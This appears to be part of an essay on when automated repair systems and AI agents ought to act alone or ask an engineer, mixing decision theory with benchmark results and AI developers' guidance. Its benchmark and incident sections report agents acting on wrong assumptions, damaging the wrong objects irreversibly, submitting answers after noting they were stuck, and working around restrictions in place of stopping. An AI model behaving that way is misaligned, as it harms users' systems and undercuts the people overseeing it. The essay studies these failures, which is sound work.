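Many hard choices in repair don't matter much. Chang says that even choosing a hairstyle or a toaster can be hard. Wang thinks tossing a coin is entirely appropriate for a choice like Lisbon or Barcelona. He also says that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and pointless. Ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, and few people have complained.

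The two philosophers disagree less in practice than in theory. Chang argues only that the comparison between the options can't justify a coin toss. She treats saving time as a separate kind of reason, and it is a strong one during an outage. *Hard Choices* also counts it as rational to "drift" into an option, for instance because it is the path of least resistance. An engineer who takes whichever repair the runbook lists first is drifting. If that is rational, she can probably let a system do it for her when little is at stake.

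Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure and the values involved, rather than on the stakes. This is more convincing for medical care, one of its examples, than for a choice between two repairs that customers would barely notice.

A team can also settle a class of hard choices in advance with a convention, such as "roll back first, then write the patch". This may satisfy Chang's requirement for a commitment, since people make the commitment and the system only applies it. Goodman explicitly allows this for fairness, where people commit to a definition and then build it into the program. But a convention can't account for reasons specific to one case, so a team that wants a fresh commitment each time will still have to ask someone.

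In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Cox (2026) gives a reason to be careful with conventions. She discusses people who know all the facts and still don't know what they ought to do. She argues that just picking a rule in advance ignores how much is at stake if the rule is wrong. Suppose a team is 60% confident that it owes customers nothing for their old logs and 40% confident that it has a duty to keep them. A rule of following the likelier view would always delete the logs, even though wrongly deleting them could be much worse than wasting 200 dollars on a bigger disk. A convention of keeping data when in doubt avoids this problem.

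When the stakes are high and every option does serious harm, many people would want a human to decide. But Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good for a machine to make a decision for which nobody is fully responsible. This is less attractive for a company's repairs, since customers who lose their records will expect someone to answer for the loss.

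Chang's third premise depends on parity, which many philosophers don't accept. If the engineer merely lacks information, the system should run another test or look up how many customers use the feature. If "better" is vague, the team can define it more precisely, and if the repairs are incomparable, the system can toss a coin. A person has to commit only if the repairs are on a par. A team can't tell from the engineer's answers which explanation is correct, but it can try the easiest remedies first. More information may show that one repair is better, and if it doesn't, a convention will settle most of the remaining cases whichever explanation is true.

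## When to let the system choose and when to ask

The system can use a learned score or a convention to choose a repair, but the team still has to decide whether the system should apply it without asking anyone.

### Five ways to divide the choice

Suppose the system has found that the disk is full, and past records suggest that the engineer would probably delete the old logs. It could do any of the following.

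| Option | What the system does | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Deletes the logs and records that it did | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |
| Act on a stated default | Announces that it assumes nobody needs the logs, then deletes them | Notice the message in time if she disagrees |
| Offer a list | Shows all three repairs with their time, cost and data loss | Pick one |
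| Ask | Asks whether anyone still needs the logs | Answer, perhaps after finding out |
| Stop and report | Leaves the disk full and sends its diagnosis | Everything else |

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts AI research agents' responses to vague requests in a similar way. The agent asks a question, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Stating an assumption works well for a research report because the reader can correct it afterwards. It is less useful when the system has just deleted an engineer's logs, because she can't get them back by correcting the assumption. Before a repair that nobody can undo, the system would have to announce its default and then wait, perhaps for ten minutes, before acting.

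A list of possible repairs suits choices that people can't fully explain, because the engineer can pick a repair without saying why. A question works better when the system lacks a particular fact, such as whether an audit is under way.

### The threshold for asking

Let p be the chance that the system's repair is the one the engineer would choose, L the loss if it isn't, and a the cost of asking her. If the system acts, it loses nothing with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, it loses a, assuming for now that her answer is always the repair she wants. It should therefore act when

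(1 − p) × L < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a ÷ L.

Suppose asking takes five minutes of the engineer's time and the system matches her choice 90% of the time.

| Loss from a mismatch | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better option | p needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Act | 83.3% |
| 13 hours (780 minutes) | 78 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask | 99.4% |

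So the same match rate justifies acting in one case and asking in the other.

If the engineer is asleep during a database outage and takes 40 minutes to respond, asking loses 45 minutes instead of five. The system should then act alone on the 13-hour risk if p is above 94.2%. It should act on the 30-minute risk whatever p is, because waiting would lose more time than a wrong choice. The system can sometimes avoid this trade-off by first doing something harmless, such as moving temporary files to another disk to free enough space for an hour.

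A single answer can also cover many cases. If the engineer's reply also applies to the next 19 full disks, asking takes only 15 seconds per disk. Asking is then worthwhile even when a mismatch wastes only 30 minutes.

When two options are equally good, like the identical standby machines, L is zero and the system should never ask. For hard choices, such as choosing between a rollback and a patch, L is harder to define because the engineer considers neither option better. Chang would have the system ask her anyway, so that a person makes the commitment.

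The loss also depends on which repair the system picks. Suppose the engineer would delete the logs 69% of the time and enlarge the disk the other 31%. If the system deletes logs she wanted to keep, the loss is 300 minutes. If it enlarges the disk when she would have deleted the logs, the loss is 18 minutes, made up of eight more minutes offline and 200 dollars, which the earlier formula counts as ten minutes. The expected loss is 0.31 × 300 = 93 minutes for deleting the logs and 0.69 × 18 = 12.4 minutes for enlarging the disk. If she can answer in five minutes, the system should ask. If an answer would take 20 minutes, it should enlarge the disk, although that lowers its match rate from 69% to 31%.

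### Rules already in use

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, can automatically fix many of the problems it finds. Its guide for people who write these fixes, *Custom Rules*, describes one that has to put quotation marks around a name. Single and double quotes both work, and the fix can't tell which the user prefers, so the guide recommends picking one arbitrarily. After making its fixes, ESLint runs all its rules again, up to ten times, and the rule about quotation marks corrects a wrong guess. A wrong guess does almost no harm because someone has already recorded the preference in that rule's settings.

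Other fixes depend on what the programmer meant. For example, a backslash that has no effect should be deleted if the programmer typed it by accident, but doubled if she wanted a backslash to appear in the text. ESLint suggests both fixes and waits for her to apply one. It does the same for any fix that might change what the program does.

Clang, a compiler for C and related languages, attaches corrections called fix-it hints to its messages. Carruth (2011) wrote in *Clarifying the roles and requirements on fixit hints in diagnostics*, a post to Clang's developers, that a hint attached directly to an error or warning must be an extremely confident fix with no other viable candidates. If several fixes are viable, Clang should show each in a separate note, and it doesn't apply fixes on notes automatically. LLVM's *r157953* (2012), a change to the manual, turned this into a rule that automatic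 hints should be "very likely" to match the user's intent. In effect, the rule requires a high p without setting a threshold.

Carruth also described an automatic fix that breaks a working program. The program first declares X as a "class" and later defines it as a "struct", two C++ keywords that mean nearly the same thing. Clang warns about this and suggests changing the second keyword to match the first. But the contents of a class are private by default, so after this change the program can no longer create an X and stops compiling. Puchert (2019), in *r362266*, later clarified in the manual that a hint on a warning must not change the meaning of the code, even for the better. It may only make the existing meaning clearer, for instance by adding parentheses.

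Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) proposes that security teams sort automated responses by their benefit and by their "regret", roughly the damage they could do to normal operations.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Already automated, such as removing confirmed malware or locking an account after repeated failed logins | Needs oversight, such as installing security patches or dealing with an attack on an essential website |
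| Low benefit | Best place to add automation, such as blocking a suspicious address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted | Investigate further before acting |

The scheme allows automation even when nobody has confirmed the threat, as long as regret is low. For example, blocking a harmless address that nobody uses does no damage. This agrees with the threshold, since a small L makes up for a low p.

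The scheme helps a team decide whether to automate one action, but it doesn't rank several low-regret repairs for the same fault. An action's category can also change from one day to the next. Deleting old logs is usually low-regret but becomes high-regret during an audit, so somebody has to keep the categories up to date.

### Learning when to ask

A team can train the system to estimate p instead of sorting actions by hand. The team collects past cases in which it knows both the system's pick and the engineer's choice, and trains a predictor to estimate how likely the two are to match. The system then acts when the estimate is above 1 − a ÷ L and asks when it is below. Researchers call this learned deferral. A variant adds asking to the list of options, with its own penalty, and trains the system to choose among them all.

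*Multiple Remediation Paths*, from Kubernaut, a project that makes software for repairing computing clusters, describes a simpler version in which a language model reports its own confidence. In one test, a faulty configuration change pointed the cluster at a security key that didn't exist, so the cluster could no longer renew its certificates. The designers expected the software to undo the change, which takes about three minutes, but the model chose to create the missing key, which takes about ten seconds. Both repairs clear the alert, but creating the key leaves the faulty configuration in place. The model reported a confidence of 0.85, below the threshold for automatic approval, so the software asked a person.

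Kubernaut presents this as good judgement, and asking was probably right. But the model produced the 0.85 itself, and Kubernaut doesn't report how often the model is right at that level of confidence. When the testers reproduced the fault, the software gave the model a record that its previous repair had succeeded, and the model picked the same repair with the same confidence. The record showed that the alert had cleared. This is evidence that the repair was plausible, but it is weak evidence of whether the engineers would have preferred to undo the change. If a fault keeps returning after the same repair, Kubernaut does add a warning to the model's instructions and recommends handing the case to a person.

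Learned deferral fails when the system is confident and wrong. Suppose it reports a 99.5% chance of matching the engineer in cases where a mismatch wastes 13 hours. It acts without asking her, because the expected loss is 3.9 minutes per case and asking takes five. If it really matches her only 95% of the time, the average loss is 39 minutes. The most dangerous errors come from missing facts, such as an audit nobody has told the system about, because its confidence doesn't drop when it lacks them.

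Confirming that a system is good enough to act alone on serious matters also takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that p is above 99.4%, a team would need to see about 470 matches in a row. Few teams face a decision with 13 hours at stake that many times. Once the system starts acting alone, nobody records what the engineer would have chosen, so the team stops getting evidence. It can still collect some by asking her about a random sample of cases, including ones where the system is confident.

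### Whether AI agents ask

Several research groups have measured what agents do when instructions leave something open. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. When the models interacted with a user, their results improved by up to 74%.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without saying how quick. The models could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about these gaps. With all the information, the models solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves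 when to ask, they solved between 4% and 24%.

The size of the drop partly reflects the researchers' choice to keep only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. An agent choosing among valid repairs, by contrast, can guess and still fix the fault. The types of failure are more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly acted on wrong assumptions and seldom detected that anything was missing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 detected this more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of p would help OpenAI's models, but Claude needed to act on uncertainty it had already detected.

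The threshold implies that an agent should ask more often when a mistake would be worse. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system where nobody could undo it. The agents could act without asking permission.

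The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would be irreversible, so the severity of a possible mistake had almost no effect on their decision to act. The clarity of the target mattered much more to the outcome. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct. When it said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, only 8.6% were. Depending on the agent, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs with an action affected the wrong object or went too far.

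How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools.

| Model and harness | Share of runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% |

Agents asked more as the target became less clear, but the danger of the action made little difference. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent with an unclear target has a specific question to ask, such as which of four branches the user means, whereas no particular fact is missing when an action is merely dangerous. They also suspect that Codex-5.1-mini asked more in its own harness because that harness has a built-in action for asking. None of these models is among today's strongest. Ji and colleagues also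 allowed only one correct action per task, so they may have counted some defensible choices as mistakes.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, in 20,160 runs. They made versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%.

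When Huang and colleagues tested agents on instructions with the constraints missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions. But the share of runs that respected the constraints fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. That comparison is harsh, because nobody had told the agents the rules they were held to. The researchers also estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when constraints were missing, partly because agents seldom asked about them.

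When an agent chooses among valid repairs, every option works, so it never gets stuck and may never notice that it has made a choice somebody cares about. This is much more like missing a constraint than missing a goal. An agent can finish the job without knowing about a constraint, but it can't get far without a goal, which gives it a reason to ask.

Training can make agents ask more. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding each question that addressed a real gap and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. In one test, an agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and complete, and for the rest it either asked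 unnecessarily or failed to ask when it should have.

Asking too often is also a problem. ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request and asks the user about any difference in how they behave. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this produces many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA* tries to find questions whose answers would change the program and then filters out the redundant ones. Comparing repairs by what they do would almost always turn up a difference, since deleting logs and enlarging a disk have little in common. The system would also need to know which differences matter to the engineer.

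### Approval without checking

The threshold assumed that the engineer always answers with the repair she wants. But many systems propose a repair and ask her to approve it, and she may approve without looking. Let v be the chance that she notices when the proposed repair isn't the one she would choose. Asking then prevents only v × (1 − p) × L of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile only if

v × (1 − p) × L > a.

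For the 13-hour loss, if p is 90% and asking takes five minutes, v has to be above 5 ÷ 78, or 6.4%, so even a fairly careless reviewer is worth consulting. If the loss from a mismatch were one hour, v would have to be above 83%. In cases like that, a request for approval mostly wastes time unless the engineer reads it carefully.

There is little direct evidence on how carefully people check. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and add that Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode that asks less often. We can't tell from this figure how many approvals were careless, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To measure v, a team could mix repairs that its engineers have already rejected into the requests on a test system and count how many of those repairs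 are approved.

People also apply different standards to similar actions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory noted that many organisations had staff approve their own automated security responses, but trusted antivirus companies to take the same actions even though they couldn't see how those companies decided.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an economic model by Aghion and Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice carried out. An engineer who approves every request has formal authority over the repairs, but in practice the system is choosing them.

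Offering a list instead of a single proposal makes it harder for the engineer to approve a fix without thinking, since she has to pick one. She may still take whichever is at the top. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, position strongly affected which of several identical stockings shoppers chose, so the system should probably vary the order. If the engineer keeps picking the first item whatever it is, the team can learn little about her preferences from her answers and shouldn't train on them.

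### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Much of this difficulty existed before computers, because a person who hires someone to do a job has to say what she wants and can't foresee everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the instructions people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one.

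As with repair rules, nobody can list every circumstance in a contract, and writing down even the obvious ones takes time. Even contracts that look complete usually have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties presumably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

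People also leave gaps in contracts deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may plan to renegotiate or let a court fill the gap. An instruction to ask before deleting data leaves the same kind of gap. The team could try to decide now which logs will matter, but it will know more when the disk is full.

Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows she could lose money, her reputation or her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad about it.

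A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system would have to predict what the people around it would consider wrong in the circumstances. They think building in one community's norms would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

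On this account, an agent that respects only the constraints it was given behaves like the robot with the boxes. The agents in Huang and colleagues' tests couldn't have known every unstated rule, but a human contractor might have guessed some of them, or at least asked before opening somebody's private files. Similarly, an experienced engineer leaves customer records alone even if no policy mentions them.

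The comparison with contracts also helps a team decide what to reward. An auto repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. The owner can count repairs but can't easily tell whether a diagnosis was honest. Economists have shown that in such cases it can be better to reward the measurable part less, or not at all. A team that trains a repair system on recovery time alone takes a similar risk, because the system could recover faster by deleting a log whose value is hard to measure.

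When a contract doesn't specify what to do, somebody must also have the authority to decide. In the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, the two parties together do best when this authority goes to the one whose unspecified decisions have the greater effect on what they produce. By analogy, a team could let the system decide where its speed matters most, such as restarting a crashed web server within seconds, and leave decisions to the engineer where her knowledge of the company matters most, such as which data it can do without. The analogy is loose, because the theory is about people with interests of their own, who need incentives to use their authority well.

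### Rules or judgement

AI developers face the same question when they decide how their models should fill gaps in instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It distinguishes two broad approaches: having the model follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating judgement and values that it can apply in context. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules have benefits such as transparency, but in *Claude's new constitution* it says it wants models to understand the reasons for the behaviour it asks of them, so that they can apply broad principles to new situations "rather than mechanically following specific rules".

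Yuval Shany observes that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that the document also ranks priorities, gives examples and sets some hard constraints (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, University of Oxford website).

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, organised around a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this framework also covers incomplete instructions, where an agent should fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its real-world effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025).

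OpenAI's wording is similar to the threshold rule. An action is sensitive to an assumption if it would be a mistake under another reading of the request, and controlling side effects keeps L small. Deleting the logs is sensitive to the assumption that nobody needs them, but enlarging the disk isn't. Anthropic's approach would presumably lead to the same concern, since a model with good judgement should realise that deleted logs might matter to someone. The two companies differ more in how they explain the behaviour they want than in what they leave to the model's judgement. Applying "as appropriate" also takes judgement, and neither company gives the model a value for L.

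Judgement doesn't guarantee that a model will stop when it should. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A team that wants a particular threshold can write it into its instructions to the model, for example "ask before deleting anything that we can't restore". It can also enforce the rule outside the model, so that the rule holds even if the model doesn't follow the instruction. Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system intercept destructive commands and either block them or hold them until a person confirms. The model would then choose only among actions whose worst outcome the team can tolerate. Such a block will sometimes stop a deletion the engineer would have wanted, but that usually delays her by only a few minutes.

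### Who answers for the choice

When a system picks a repair that somebody regrets, several people contributed to that choice. One person set the threshold by deciding that the system could act alone on this kind of fault. Another may have estimated the loss from a mismatch, or forgotten to tell the system about an audit. The vendor supplied the estimate of p, and an engineer may have approved the repair.

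It seems fair to hold people responsible for the parts they controlled. If a manager lets the system delete logs without asking because he thinks nobody would ever lose more than half an hour without them, and an auditor then needs those logs, he is responsible for a bad estimate of L, even though he never saw the disk. Responsibility shifts towards the vendor if it advertised a 99% match rate and the system achieved 90%. If an engineer had two seconds to approve a repair she couldn't inspect, her authority was mostly formal, and blaming her would mainly protect whoever designed the approval step.

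A company that blames the user, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, may be right about who set the permissions. But setting permissions is also a decision to delegate, and whoever makes it should be able to say which repairs the system is supposed to choose among.

These are principles for running a team, and a court might divide legal liability differently. To apply them, a team needs the system to log not only the repair but also the options it considered, its estimates of p and L, who set the threshold and whether anyone had a realistic chance to object. Most repair records leave out the alternatives, so a team would often struggle to show afterwards that there had been a choice.
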